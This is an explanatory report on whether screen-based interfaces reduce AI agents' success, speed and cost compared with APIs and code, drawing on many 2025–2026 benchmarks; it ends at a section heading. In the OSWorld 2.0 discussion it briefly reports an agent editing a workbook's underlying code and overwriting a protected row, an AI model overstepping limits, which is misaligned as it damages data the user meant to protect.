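# Do Software Interfaces Built for Humans Slow Down AI Agents?

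## What is a human-oriented interface, and what would it mean for one to slow an agent?

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, that can take actions as well as answer questions. It receives a goal, then repeatedly chooses an action and observes the result until it stops. An agent has to operate software to keep accounts, edit a drawing or run a factory's control program. It does this through an interface, which is whatever the software lets it observe and do.

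A *human-oriented interface* is designed for a person's eyes, hands and pace. The most familiar kind is the graphical user interface (GUI), which a person operates by looking at a screen, clicking and typing. Interactive debuggers and the old text consoles that some banks and industrial plants still run are also human-oriented. A *programmatic interface* takes text commands or function calls instead. Its best-known form is the API (application programming interface), a defined set of calls that one program uses to operate another. Agents now use both kinds of interface. Agents that work through screenshots, mouse and keyboard are called *computer-use agents*.

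### One cell, edited twice

Take a spreadsheet with five expenses in cells B2 to B6. The agent has to put their sum in B7 and save the file.

To work through the screen, the agent first requests a screenshot, which the software around the model captures and returns. The model finds cell B7 in the image and outputs the position to click, say 734 pixels from the left edge and 512 from the top. Then it types the formula =SUM(B2:B6), presses Return, presses Ctrl+S, and requests a second screenshot to check whether a total has appeared and whether the program has opened a dialog about file formats. If there is a dialog, the agent repeats this cycle, called the observe-and-act loop.

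Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer guide to this feature, describes the loop. Claude can choose from 17 actions, including clicks, drags, key presses, scrolling, waiting and a zoom for small print. The developer's own program carries out each action and returns the result. If that program shrinks a screenshot to fit the image size limits, it must also scale Claude's coordinates back up, or the clicks will miss. Each screenshot uses roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, the word fragments providers count to bill for a model's input.

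The spreadsheet edit takes six requests from the model and a closing message if Claude performs one action at a time. Claude can also send several actions together, which reduces the count to two requests. The first is for a screenshot, and the second is a batch containing the click, the typing, both key presses and a final screenshot. Claude has to plan the whole batch before seeing what any part of it does, so Anthropic tells developers to stop at the first action that fails. But a mistaken click on B8 doesn't count as a failure, because the mouse went to the coordinates it was given. The mistake is visible only in the final screenshot.

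If the spreadsheet is in Google Sheets, a single call can make the same edit. Google's reference page for that call, *Method*, lists its inputs as the spreadsheet's identifier, the range to change, the new value, and an option that controls how Sheets interprets the value. The call returns a short structured text with the range that changed and the number of rows, columns and cells affected. For a file on disk, *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) gives the equivalent in Python, a few lines that open the workbook, assign the formula to B7 and save. The paper shows this code alongside a screenshot-and-click version of the same edit, which is the source of the coordinates above.

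The call can go wrong too. According to Google's *Read & write cell values*, one setting of the interpretation option parses the input as if a person had typed it into the sheet, while the other stores it as plain text. An agent that enters a formula with the plain-text setting leaves "=SUM(B2:B6)" in the cell instead of a total. The reply would still report one updated cell and by default omit its contents, so the agent could miss an error that someone looking at the screen would notice at once.

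### Between the screenshot and the function call

Several other interfaces lie between these two, and a single agent may have more than one of them.

| Interface | What the agent receives | What the agent sends |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | A picture of the display | Clicks at coordinates, keystrokes |
| Accessibility tree | A text list of the on-screen controls, of the sort that screen readers for blind users rely on | An action on a named control |
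| Web page source | The page's underlying code and structure | An action on an element of that structure |
| Interactive terminal program | Text that changes as the session proceeds | One line or keystroke, then a wait for the next prompt |
| One-shot command line | The output of a finished command | One complete command |
| API | A structured reply | One call with its arguments |
| MCP tools | Descriptions of the available tools, then their replies | A call to one tool |
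| Free code execution | Whatever the code prints or saves | A program of the agent's own |

An interface can work entirely in text and still be designed for humans rather than programs. A debugger that pauses a program, shows a prompt and waits for the next instruction uses only text, but it is designed for a person who remembers what happened at earlier prompts. An accessibility tree describes buttons in text, so the agent doesn't have to find them in an image, but it still has to press the same buttons in the same order.

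Not every programmatic interface suits an agent, either. *A Decade in a Day* (Wu, Tao and Guo, 2026) points out that a software development kit, the library of calls through which programmers extend an application, is also designed for human developers, who are expected to search the documentation, learn how the application organises its objects and debug low-level calls. Wu and colleagues gave one agent the same map-making task in two releases of QGIS, a geographic information program, using a programmatic interface in both. In the older release, the agent had to build eleven value ranges by hand and failed after 33 turns. In the newer release, a single operation generates all the ranges from one interval width, and the agent succeeded in 11 turns. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of offering tools to a language model, addresses part of this problem, but according to Wu and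 colleagues, work around it has mainly made existing operations easier for agents to find and call.

Agents can use more programs through the screen than through APIs. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that many important applications have incomplete or inaccessible APIs. An agent with a mouse can operate old and proprietary programs without special integration. An agent with an API can finish a complex task in one reliable call, but only if someone has already defined that call, as *UItron* (2025) notes. Agents that can run arbitrary code are less limited by predefined calls when they can access the underlying files.

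### Harnesses and wrappers

A language model needs other software to capture the screen and move the mouse. This software, called the *harness*, supplies the model's observations, tools and memory, and sets its limits. In the spreadsheet example, the harness took the screenshots and carried out the clicks. It would also have controlled how many old screenshots to keep and when to end the attempt. Anthropic calls this an agent harness, or scaffold, and distinguishes it from an evaluation harness, which runs a set of test tasks and grades the outcomes. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) aims to clarify these terms, whose usage varies.

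A *wrapper* is added software that lets an agent operate a human-oriented program through programmatic calls. For example, somebody might write a function that takes a file name, a cell and a value, then operates the spreadsheet program to enter the value in that cell. The software's maker usually provides an API, but anyone with access to the program, including an agent, can try to write a wrapper.

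Differences between harnesses can easily be mistaken for differences between interfaces. In *WeaveBench*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added the same ten screen-control tools to several harnesses that already had command-line access, and ran 114 long tasks that call for both. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 41.2% of them in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, and 13.2% in Codex CLI, OpenAI's. The model and the screen tools were the same, so the screen cannot explain the gap. Similarly, running Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $7.80 a task in Yang and colleagues' harness, which works mainly through code, and about $72 in one that drives the model by screenshots. But the cheaper harness also added an independent checker, helper agents and a different way of managing memory, so the ninefold saving is the combined effect of these additions and the switch to code.

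### Three measures of friction

*Interface friction* is the loss in success, time or cost when the same model does the same task through a human-oriented interface instead of a programmatic one. The starting state and the grader must also stay the same. Under those conditions friction consists of three separate quantities:

- success: the success rate through the programmatic interface minus the rate through the human-oriented one, in percentage points;
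- time: the average time through the human-oriented interface divided by the average time through the programmatic one;
- cost: the same ratio for money spent.

If there is no friction, the difference is zero and both ratios are one. A negative difference, or a ratio below one, means the human-oriented interface did better. Two invented cases show how much these quantities can differ.

| Invented case | Success, screen / API | Minutes per task, screen / API | Cost per task, screen / API | Friction |
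|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering invoices | 91% / 92% | 10 / 2 | $1.20 / $0.15 | 1 point; 5 times; 8 times |
| Drawing floor plans | 40% / 75% | 6 / 5 | $0.60 / $0.50 | 35 points; 1.2 times; 1.2 times |

The screen hardly affects the success rate for invoices or the time taken for floor plans, so looking at only one of these measures would hide its effect on one of the tasks.

Real results can resemble the invoice case. When Wu and colleagues replaced applications' native development kits with commands made for agents, success rose by only 3.8 points for one model and 3.5 for another, while the tokens used to run the tasks fell by about 73%. Models with the same score can also differ in speed. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) found that Kimi K3 matched GPT-6 Astra's score on one set of desktop tasks but took 4.4 times as long per task, though both worked through the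 screen.

Each quantity depends on how it is measured. For time, Aggarwal and colleagues start the clock when the agent receives its instruction and stop it when the agent finishes or reaches a limit, which excludes the minutes spent preparing the machine. Failed attempts can mislead, because an agent that gives up after ten seconds looks fast. Wu and colleagues therefore kept only the tasks that a model had solved in every release when they compared how much work agents did across software releases.

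Success rates depend heavily on what counts as a pass. In Yang and colleagues' baseline runs, Claude Opus 4.8 worked from screenshots and fully completed 20.6% of tasks, but it scored 54.8% with partial credit. Wu and colleagues count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, a common convention that can shrink the gap between interfaces. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of success on each attempt through the screen and a 90% chance through an API, with every task equally hard and every attempt independent. Over three attempts, the chances become 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6% and 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9%, so the gap shrinks from 30 points to about six.

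A *matched comparison* is a test that holds everything but the interface fixed. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built one in *GUI vs. CLI*. For 440 tasks in 18 applications, they rewrote step-by-step instructions as plain descriptions of the desired result, so that the wording would favour neither interface, and they gave screen agents and command-line agents the same starting files and automatic checks. To prevent shortcuts, they barred screen agents from running code and required command-line agents to use a prepared set of application commands rather than edit the output files directly. The ban on direct editing limits what the comparison covers, since an agent working in an office would often be free to edit the file.

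### Why the distinction matters

An agent that scores low when working through a screen may lack the skill being tested, or it may only have trouble with the interface. Suppose an agent completes 40% of the floor-plan tasks. If the model can't draft well enough, a forecaster should expect people to keep doing that work until models improve. If the menus are the obstacle, agents could take over the work as soon as the vendor publishes a good API, even without a better model. The same ambiguity affects some assessments of dangerous capabilities. An evaluator who tests whether a model can misuse laboratory or industrial software, but only lets it use the program's windows, might record a failure that a determined user could overcome with some added code.

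Li and colleagues asked whether the low pass rates on their own benchmark reflected "harness friction" more than real difficulty. They reran the models with only the screen tools and with only the command line. No model scored above 3.5% in either setting, while the best model reached 35.1% with both in the same harness. But they had picked tasks that need both, so scores were expected to collapse when either was removed, and the result does little to rule out friction. They also trace the screen-only failures to screenshots overflowing the model's context window, which is a limit of the interface and the harness as much as of the model.

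Researchers disagree about how much friction will matter in the long run. Yang and colleagues give a reason to think it will last. A screenshot shows only part of a program's state. A cell that displays 1,240 may hold a formula or a typed number, and even an agent with better vision couldn't tell which from the screenshot. The agent can click on the cell to find out, but that takes another step. *ASIL* (2026) questions whether the screenshot-and-click loop should remain the default and proposes working through file formats, scripting and service APIs instead.

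Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, regard the loss in success as temporary. They expect sufficiently capable agents to do equally well through a GUI or an API, "although efficiency may differ", so GUIs could remain slower and more costly for agents to use. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *API Agents vs. GUI Agents*, expected the distinction between API and GUI agents to blur as hybrids spread.

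Others doubt that operating the screen was ever the main limit. Yu Su (2025), in *Computer Use*, argued that using a computer takes far more than clicking and typing, including planning, memory, knowledge of the user's habits and the unwritten know-how of a workplace. Su thought that agents might fall short of real autonomy for years. Agents then scored around 30 to 60% on academic benchmarks. By September 2026, Aggarwal and colleagues listed models with reported scores of 78.7% to 86.1% on OSWorld-Verified, a standard set of desktop tasks on which the human reference score is 72.4%. Yang and colleagues, though critical of screenshots, also found limits that a better interface did not remove. Their checker inspected the saved files directly but still approved 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it, most of them wrong because the agent had reasoned incorrectly and produced a wrong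 value.

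## Why is a screen harder for an agent than a function call?

To click on cell B7, the agent in the spreadsheet example has to read the screenshot correctly, choose the right point in it, allow for anything it leaves out, and act before the screen changes. A call that names B7 avoids most of these difficulties, but the agent can still enter the wrong formula through either interface. How much a better interface would help therefore depends on how many failures come from operating the screen rather than from bad plans, missing knowledge or careless checking, which can happen with any interface.

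### Misread screens and missed targets

An agent that misreads $1,240 on a screen as $1,290 may carry the wrong figure through a whole set of accounts. An agent can also make a *grounding* error, which means it fails to match the intended action to the right place on the screen, such as when it tries to close a window but clicks just beside the cross. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows the open-weight model MiniMax M3 missing the cross in this way, and reports that Claude and GPT-5.6 models rarely do.

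Some screens are harder for agents to read than others. *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists features that suit people but cause problems for agents, such as icons without labels and feedback that appears only briefly or while the mouse hovers over a control. An agent that works from still images may miss brief feedback that a person watching continuously would see.

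To test whether such features matter, Liu and colleagues built pairs of interfaces that had similar functions but different designs. The revised versions kept important information visible and controls in the same place, had explicit forward and back buttons, and explained common procedures. With the same agents, the redesign raised success rates by as much as 46 percentage points on tasks that depended on the changed parts of the interface. This shows that screen design alone can cause failures, though a frontier model doing ordinary work would probably gain less from the redesign, since these agents ran on small models and were tested on tasks the changes affected.

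### What a screenshot leaves out

As with the cell that may hold either a formula or a typed number, different states of a computer can look the same on screen. Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026), in *Desktop-Delta Bench*, write the state of a desktop at time *t* as

s = (v, h, p, r, c)

where *v* is what is visible, *h* is hidden application state such as the clipboard or unsaved changes, *p* is the contents of saved files, *r* is the state of running programs, and *c* is the context of the task, including its constraints. A screenshot is o = R(s), where R is the process that draws the screen. Two states can produce nearly identical pictures. A saved file and an unsaved one may differ by one character in the title bar.

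An agent needs extra steps to tell such states apart through the screen. An API can return the hidden value directly if its developers included it in the reply.

Pillai and colleagues also tested how well models can reconstruct what happened between screenshots. They recorded people doing office work on Linux and kept 2,013 test items that had one defensible answer. In the first test, models had to put three shuffled screenshots in order. When all three came from the same recording, the best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, ordered 65.1% of the triples correctly, compared with 16.7% for random guessing. In other triples, one screenshot came from a different recording, much as an agent's history might include a stale or unrelated window. In its best setting for finding the unrelated screenshot, Claude Opus 4.8 identified it 97.1% of the time, but it also ordered the other two correctly in only 51.4%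 of all cases.

In the second test, models saw screenshots from just before and just after an action and had to identify the action. The best models had F1 scores of 0.96 for clicks and about 0.76 for drags. Both missed cases and false alarms lower F1, and a perfect score is 1. For keyboard commands, the best model named the exact keys only 46.4% of the time.

These figures suggest that models have trouble inferring progress from screenshots alone, which an agent must do whenever it checks whether its last few actions worked. They aren't failure rates for single steps, because the shuffled screenshots were seconds or minutes apart, with many actions between them, and a working agent has a record of the action it just sent.

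### Moving screens and crowded memory

A screenshot is already out of date when the model starts processing it. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, describes a travel-booking page with a pop-up that keeps moving. The agent picks the right coordinates for the close button, but the button has moved by the time the click arrives. A function that closes the pop-up by name would work wherever the pop-up was.

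Continuous motion of this kind affects only six of the 108 tasks. In ten tasks, the facts change as the agent works, for example when a chat message revises a budget. An API wouldn't solve that problem unless it alerted the agent or the agent checked for messages.

Screenshots also take up room in the model's context, the limited amount of material it can consider at once. Anthropic quotes 1,000 to 1,800 tokens per screenshot, so 318 screenshots would need roughly 320,000 to 570,000 tokens. Many harnesses discard older screenshots, and Pillai and colleagues note that keeping three is common. The agent then has only its notes on anything it saw earlier. In an expense-claim task from *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.7 gathered most of the evidence but lost exact allowance and attachment details before submitting the form.

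Wang and colleagues ran into the same limit when they asked models to judge complete recordings of agents. The recordings averaged about 145,000 input tokens each. Of the models they tried, only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could process whole recordings. The others returned errors about request size, image count or context length. Command output can also fill a context, but an agent can often request only the lines it needs.

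### How small errors add up

If every step succeeds with probability *p*, errors are independent, and any uncorrected error ruins the task, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. The spreadsheet example has four steps: the click, the typing, Return and Ctrl+S. If each were 99% reliable, all four would succeed 96% of the time, compared with 99% for a single call with the same reliability.

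That small difference grows as tasks get longer. Tasks in the original OSWorld take agents about 30 steps, while Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 on *OSWorld 2.0*.

| Errors per step | Errors repaired | 30 steps | 318 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 74% succeed | 4% succeed |
| 1% | Nine in ten | 97% succeed | 73% succeed |

Repairing nine errors in ten leaves one harmful error per thousand steps, which helps as much as cutting the model's error rate tenfold. Reducing the number of steps has almost the same effect. If each function call replaced ten screen actions, the 318 steps would become about 32 calls. At 99% reliability per call, the whole task would also succeed 73% of the time, without any repairs.

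The assumption of independence is a simplification. Difficulty varies between tasks. Suppose that half of all tasks have perfectly reliable steps and half have steps that are 98% reliable. The average is still 99%, but about 50% of 318-step tasks would succeed instead of 4%, because the easy half would never fail. One error can also cause others, as when an agent opens the wrong file and then makes the intended edits to it. Some errors do no harm. The 318 steps also include the agent's detours and corrections, so a more direct route might have needed far fewer.

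The formula matches real scores only by chance. Leading agents complete 79 to 83% of the original OSWorld tasks. Extending those rates from 30 steps to 318 predicts 8 to 14% on OSWorld 2.0, and Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% when it took one action at a time. But Opus 4.8 needed only about 190 steps in the same setting. The formula predicts 32% based on its 83.5% on the older tasks, but Opus 4.8 completed only 18.5%. The newer tasks are harder in ways that the number of steps doesn't measure.

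### Failing to notice that an action failed

An agent can repair nine errors in ten only if it notices them. In 36 of the 122 genuine failures studied in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the decisive mistake was repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page still showed "No Results". In *OSWorld 2.0*, recovery and repair made up less than 7% of agents' activity. That share doesn't show how many errors the agents noticed, but they left many uncorrected.

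Pointing out an agent's error helps only some of the time. In *CUADebug*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took 144 failed runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet and restarted each one just before the step where people judged it had gone wrong. Given only the history of the run, the agent completed 20 tasks. When a person explained the mistake and how to correct it, the agent fixed the original error in 75 runs and completed 46 tasks. So at least 29 runs failed even after the agent had fixed the original error. The sample includes only failed runs, so it leaves out every error that the agent caught in time, and the model is old.

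Separate models that check an agent's work have similar trouble. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,019 recorded runs, had people label each as a success or a failure, and asked 27 models to do the same. On the 284 hardest runs, the best model was right less than 70% of the time. The models' usual mistake was to accept a failed run that the agent had reported as a success, and they relied more on the agent's account than on the screenshots.

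A function call can make some of these mistakes easier to notice, because it may return an error or indicate that no records changed. But it can't show whether the agent made the right change, and even the file-reading checker that Yang and colleagues built missed most flawed results.

### Measuring progress inside a task

Most benchmarks grade only the final result, so an agent that fails at the first step scores the same as one that fails at the last. Wang and colleagues designed OSWorld-Pro to measure partial progress. It has 305 tasks divided into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, and most subgoals depend on earlier ones. Annotators spent more than 5,000 hours labelling recorded runs, producing 67,264 labels. For every step, they marked which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it.

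The labels were used to choose a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to judge new runs. It agreed with the human verdict on subgoal completion 94.1% of the time, close to the 95.6% for a second human. It was much less reliable at judging whether a single step made progress, so the step-level figures below are approximate.

Opus 4.8 had the best result, completing every feasible subgoal in 77.7% of tasks, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 75.7%. Wang and colleagues cite 83.4% for the top Opus model on OSWorld. The two benchmarks use different tasks and graders, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of task length alone.

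The paper reports the share of steps that advanced a feasible subgoal for each kind of action. This is the closest it comes to reporting an overall rate of click errors.

| Model | Tasks completed | Clicks that advanced a subgoal | Drags and pointer moves that did | All steps that did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 89.0% | 73.9% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 92.5% | 74.3% | 89.6% |
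| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7% | 86.3% | 41.0% | 80.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 86.9% | 66.5% | 78.9% |
| MiniMax M3 | 28.9% | 39.0% | 24.2% | 49.7% |

Eleven per cent of Opus 5's clicks made no progress, but not all of them missed their target. Under the annotation rules, a redundant check or an accurate click on the wrong menu also counts as no progress. Opus 5's clicks did slightly better than its average step.

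Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, the two older Opus models, the share of useful drags and pointer moves rose from 41.0% to 74.3%, and clicks improved too. The share of tasks completed rose by only one point, but the average number of steps per task fell from 99 to 67. The models differ in other ways and each ran only once, but this suggests that Opus 4.7's poor pointer control added steps more than it caused failures.

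Agents also wasted effort on irrelevant actions, which Wang and colleagues report can occur even in runs where the agent completes every subgoal. They give no overall rate for these actions either, but they describe one run in which Opus 5 spent 59 consecutive steps on actions unrelated to its goal.

Real errors in these results depart far from the simple formula. Opus 5 averaged 76 steps per task, and 13.5% of its steps on feasible subgoals made no progress. If each of those steps had made the task fail, it would have completed almost nothing. Failures also cluster. Opus 5 completed 85.6% of feasible subgoals, and if success on each had been independent, it would have finished about 25% of nine-subgoal tasks instead of 75.7%. One blocked subgoal often prevents the agent from reaching several others, so a few bad runs account for many of the missed subgoals.

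### Which failures would a wrapper cure?

Two groups of researchers traced failed runs to the earliest decisive mistake. Zhang and colleagues examined 204 failures on OSWorld, most of them by Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Dong and colleagues studied failures on OSWorld and four web benchmarks, excluding runs that the benchmarks had wrongly marked as failures.

| Where the failure began | Zhang and colleagues | Dong and colleagues |
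|---|---|---|
| Reading the screen | 36 (18%) | No separate category |
| Clicking, typing and other execution | 25 (12%) | 17 (14%) |
| Planning and keeping to the task | 110 (54%) | 43 (35%) |
| Checking results | Included in planning | 48 (39%) |
| Environment, other or unclear | 33 (16%) | 14 (11%) |

By these counts, between 14% and 30% of failures began with reading or operating the screen. A good wrapper could prevent many of them, though an agent can also call a function with the wrong arguments. Sun and colleagues also found reasoning or planning errors in 86% of failed runs, but they allowed several causes per run, so many of those runs may have had screen errors too.

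*OSWorld 2.0* describes failures that a wrapper would not fix. In one task, the agent has to rebuild a metal bracket from an engineering drawing in FreeCAD, a design program. Agents read the dimensions but produced a plausible part with the wrong geometry. Another task asks the agent to record approved purchases in a workbook while new instructions arrive by chat. GPT-5.5 edited the file's underlying code, which let it overwrite a protected row. Opus 4.7 worked closer to the visible interface and kept the workbook intact, but missed one of the approvals. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that failures on these long tasks are "not about basic GUI control or coding".

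Their own results complicate that conclusion, because only 11% of the tasks that a skilled person could finish in under half an hour were also easy for agents. They attribute much of this gap to quick reactions and visual checks, such as closing a moving pop-up or inspecting an edited image, which agents can't do reliably from occasional screenshots. A wrapper could help with the pop-up, but the agent would still have to judge the image.

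Planning failures are also hard to separate from interface failures. An agent may plan badly because using the screen involves a long route through menus that a single call would replace, or because it has lost an instruction from a crowded context. Zhou and colleagues audited 80 screen failures and attributed 61.3% to carrying out the application's workflow and the rest to navigation and finding controls. Some of those workflow errors might not occur if a single call replaced the workflow. Labellers can disagree about such cases. The two models that did the first round of labelling for Dong and colleagues had an agreement score of only 0.41 on causes, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

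The largest uncertainty is about the 36 runs in which agents repeated an action that did nothing. Dong and colleagues classify these as failures of checking, and a more attentive agent would have noticed the unchanged screen. But a plain error message might also have stopped the repetition. A programmatic interface that prevented all 36 of these failures as well as the 17 execution errors would remove 43% of the failures in the sample, rather than the 14% from execution errors alone.

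## With the task held fixed, do agents succeed less often through a screen?

Counting the causes of failed runs can only suggest how much a better interface would help. Researchers have run several direct tests, in which they gave agents the same tasks through a screen and through commands and compared the agents' success rates. The results range from a 41-point lead for the screen to a 47-point lead for commands.

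These results vary partly because "commands" can mean very different things. In some tests the agent had a fixed list of prepared commands, while in others it could write any program. The tests also cover different kinds of work, and some compare different models.

### When commands are missing

In the matched comparison by Zhou and colleagues, the best screen agent, GPT-5.4, passed 59.1% of the 440 desktop tasks, and the best command-line agent, GPT-5.5, passed 48.2%. GPT-5.5 is the newer model and had no screen run, so the 11-point gap combines a difference in interface with a difference in model. Three models used both interfaces, and their success rates were higher through the screen by much wider margins: 35 points for GPT-5.4 (59.1% against 24.3%), 32 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 24 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These pairs aren't perfectly matched either, because the command-line agents ran in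 different harnesses, Codex and Claude Code.

Many of the commands these agents needed were missing or faulty. The agents used commands from CLI-Anything, a project that packages desktop programs as command-line tools for agents. Zhou and colleagues inspected the code behind the commands and found that only 37.6% of the checks available to the grader had a command that could reliably produce the required result.

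The pass rate can exceed that share, because the share counts each check once, however many tasks use it, and leaves out commands that work only in some circumstances. But a single failed check fails the whole task. Zhou and colleagues started from the tasks in *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which have about seven checks each.

Zhou and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 add and fix commands until, in tests, the commands could satisfy every check. With the repaired commands, GPT-5.5 passed 69.3% of the tasks, 21 percentage points more than before.

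The 69.3% is an upper bound because GPT-5.5 could read the grading code and keep testing each repair against it. Someone writing commands for an application normally has to guess which features users will need. New tasks might need features that the grading code doesn't check. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether anyone could build such complete command sets without access to that code.

Even with full coverage, 135 tasks remained unsolved. An agent can have every command it needs and still choose the wrong one or combine the right ones badly. GPT-5.5 never worked through the screen, so its 10-point lead over GPT-5.4's screen result doesn't show how much the repaired interface contributed.

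The bound also applies only to prepared commands, because the agents couldn't write their own code to change a file. They had instructions to declare a task infeasible if the prepared commands couldn't complete it. One task asked for new labels on four objects in a FreeCAD design. The command-line tool crashed when it tried to read FreeCAD's file as if it were in the tool's own format. The agent looked for another command, found none, and gave up. An agent free to write code could have tried FreeCAD's scripting interface.

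The ban kept agents from bypassing the interface, but it also meant that they failed tasks when a command they needed was missing. The 48.2% therefore measures how well an agent does with one particular set of commands.

An older study, *MCPWorld* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), had the same problem. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 201 tasks in ten open-source applications, including the code editor VS Code and the 3D program Blender. The agent completed 70.65% of tasks through the screen, 53.23% with only the applications' MCP tools, and 75.12% with both. The study attributed 48% of the tools-only failures to functions the tools didn't offer.

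The order changed on the longest tasks, which Yan and colleagues defined by the number of steps a person needs in the GUI.

| Steps for a person | Tasks | Screen | Tools only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 73 | 90.4% | 63.0% | 90.4% |
| 5 to 10 | 83 | 72.3% | 51.8% | 74.7% |
| More than 10 | 45 | 35.6% | 40.0% | 51.1% |

This fits the idea that small errors accumulate over a long series of clicks, but the evidence is weak. On the longest tasks, the percentages correspond to 18 successes with tools and 16 through the screen, and a difference of two tasks could easily be chance. The agent with both interfaces completed 23, a larger lead.

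The study also limited each attempt to 300 seconds. About 11 of the 59 screen failures were timeouts, while none of the tools-only failures were. The lower success rate through the screen therefore partly reflects slowness, and a longer limit might have reversed the two-task difference. The study's largest weakness is that the "GUI-only" agent could also run shell commands, so its 70.65% success rate overstates what the model could do with just a screen, mouse and keyboard.

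### Why each kind of agent failed

Zhou and colleagues randomly sampled 80 failed runs from each of their two best agents and assigned each run one main cause. For the command-line agent, 75 of the 80 failures came from missing commands or commands that didn't work as documented. None of the screen agent's failures had that cause. Most were the workflow errors mentioned earlier, such as doing things in the wrong order or stopping too early. In the rest, the agent failed to find the right control.

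Two tasks in Audacity, a sound editor, show the difference. One asked the agent to change the default sample format. The prepared commands didn't include the program's general preferences, so the command-line agent changed a similarly named setting and left the real one unchanged. The other task asked for three labels on a recording and a text file listing them. The screen agent placed the labels at the right times and opened the export dialog, but the program hadn't written the file, and the agent stopped without checking.

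Better commands could prevent the first kind of failure. Wu and colleagues, for instance, gave agents separate commands for reading a file's state, along with error messages that indicate what to fix. The screen agent could have noticed its mistake by looking for the exported file.

Some of the command-line failures are open to dispute. One task asked the agent to add a sphere to a FreeCAD document and label it "Planet". The command-line agent created a sphere and used "Planet" as both its label and its internal name. The grader failed the task because it checked for the internal name "Sphere", which FreeCAD's window assigns automatically, although the instruction never mentioned an internal name. So even using the same grader for both interfaces can favour the screen, if the grader checks for defaults that the application's window fills in.

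Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the screen agent failed because it didn't know the procedures. For 176 tasks, they gave GPT-5.4 written directions listing the menu paths, the order of actions and the dialogs to confirm. Its pass rate rose from 59.7% to 60.2%, a net gain of one task. Most of the failures on these tasks must have had other causes, such as clicking the wrong control or losing track of what it had already done.

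These counts are better evidence of what types of failure occur than of how common each type is. The two agents failed on different tasks and used different models. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a screen agent's failure to find a control often overlaps with its failure to follow a procedure.

### When both interfaces allow the same work

The loss in success nearly disappears in two studies where the programmatic interface was not missing important functions.

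Aggarwal and Welleck made the two interfaces equivalent by building the software themselves. They wrote four applications for research competitions in which an agent has to move through a scene or mark objects in it. One displays a first-person view of a building, with buttons for moving and turning. Another plays a video in which the agent marks the objects that match a description. They also gave each application an API with the same operations, then ran the same model through both interfaces.

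The agent ended within three metres of its destination on 85.2% of routes through the screen and 83.9% through the API. In a second navigation task, where the agent can ask a guide for directions, it succeeded 63.4% of the time through the screen and 67.4% through the API. The other two competitions grade how accurately the agent marks objects, from 0 to 100. The agent scored 1.4 points higher through the screen than through the API on 3D scans, and 1.2 points lower on videos.

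Aggarwal and Welleck don't give the number of tasks or the margins of error. With 100 tasks in each condition, chance alone would often produce a gap of four points. The software is also unusually simple to operate, since each application has a few controls chosen for one purpose and none of the nested menus of an office program. The work depends on judging images, which an agent has to do with either interface. The results show that clicking need not reduce success by much, but they don't measure how often agents would get lost in a large commercial application.

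In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) studied more ordinary work. They collected 729 tasks on three business platforms: ServiceNow (IT requests), GitLab (software projects) and ERPNext (company records). Each model attempted the tasks in three ways: through a web browser, through a fixed set of MCP tools, and by writing code in a terminal to call the platforms' APIs directly.

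| Model | Browser | Fixed tools | Free code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.9% | 39.2% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.4% | 38.8% | 73.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.2% | 32.9% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.9% | 37.1% | 77.5% |

Agents limited to fixed tools had success rates 32 to 41 points lower than agents using the browser. When agents could write code freely, three of the four models did about as well as in the browser, and Gemini did 8.6 points better. The fixed-tool and free-code agents used the same models on the same platforms, so the large difference between them comes from what they were able to do.

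Bechard and colleagues describe agents trying to order an iPad on ServiceNow. The agent with fixed tools found the iPad in the catalogue but had no tool for placing an order, so it filed a support ticket instead. The coding agent made formatting errors and tried addresses that didn't exist, but it kept trying alternatives until one worked. The browser agent reached the catalogue page, then got lost in a page embedded within another page and never finished the order.

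Having more tools didn't solve the problem. ServiceNow's tool set had 83, yet agents limited to it completed at most 18.5% of the ServiceNow tasks. ERPNext's had seven, but these could create, read, change or delete any type of record, and agents using them completed more than half of the ERPNext tasks. Bechard and colleagues note that the weakness lies in these tool sets and that MCP doesn't require narrow tools.

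However, besides seeing the screen, their browser agent could read a text list of the controls on each page and run JavaScript code inside the browser. An agent with only screenshots and a mouse might have done worse. The quality of each platform's interfaces also seems to matter. All four models did better with free code than with the browser on ServiceNow, but worse with it on GitLab.

### Which tasks the researchers chose

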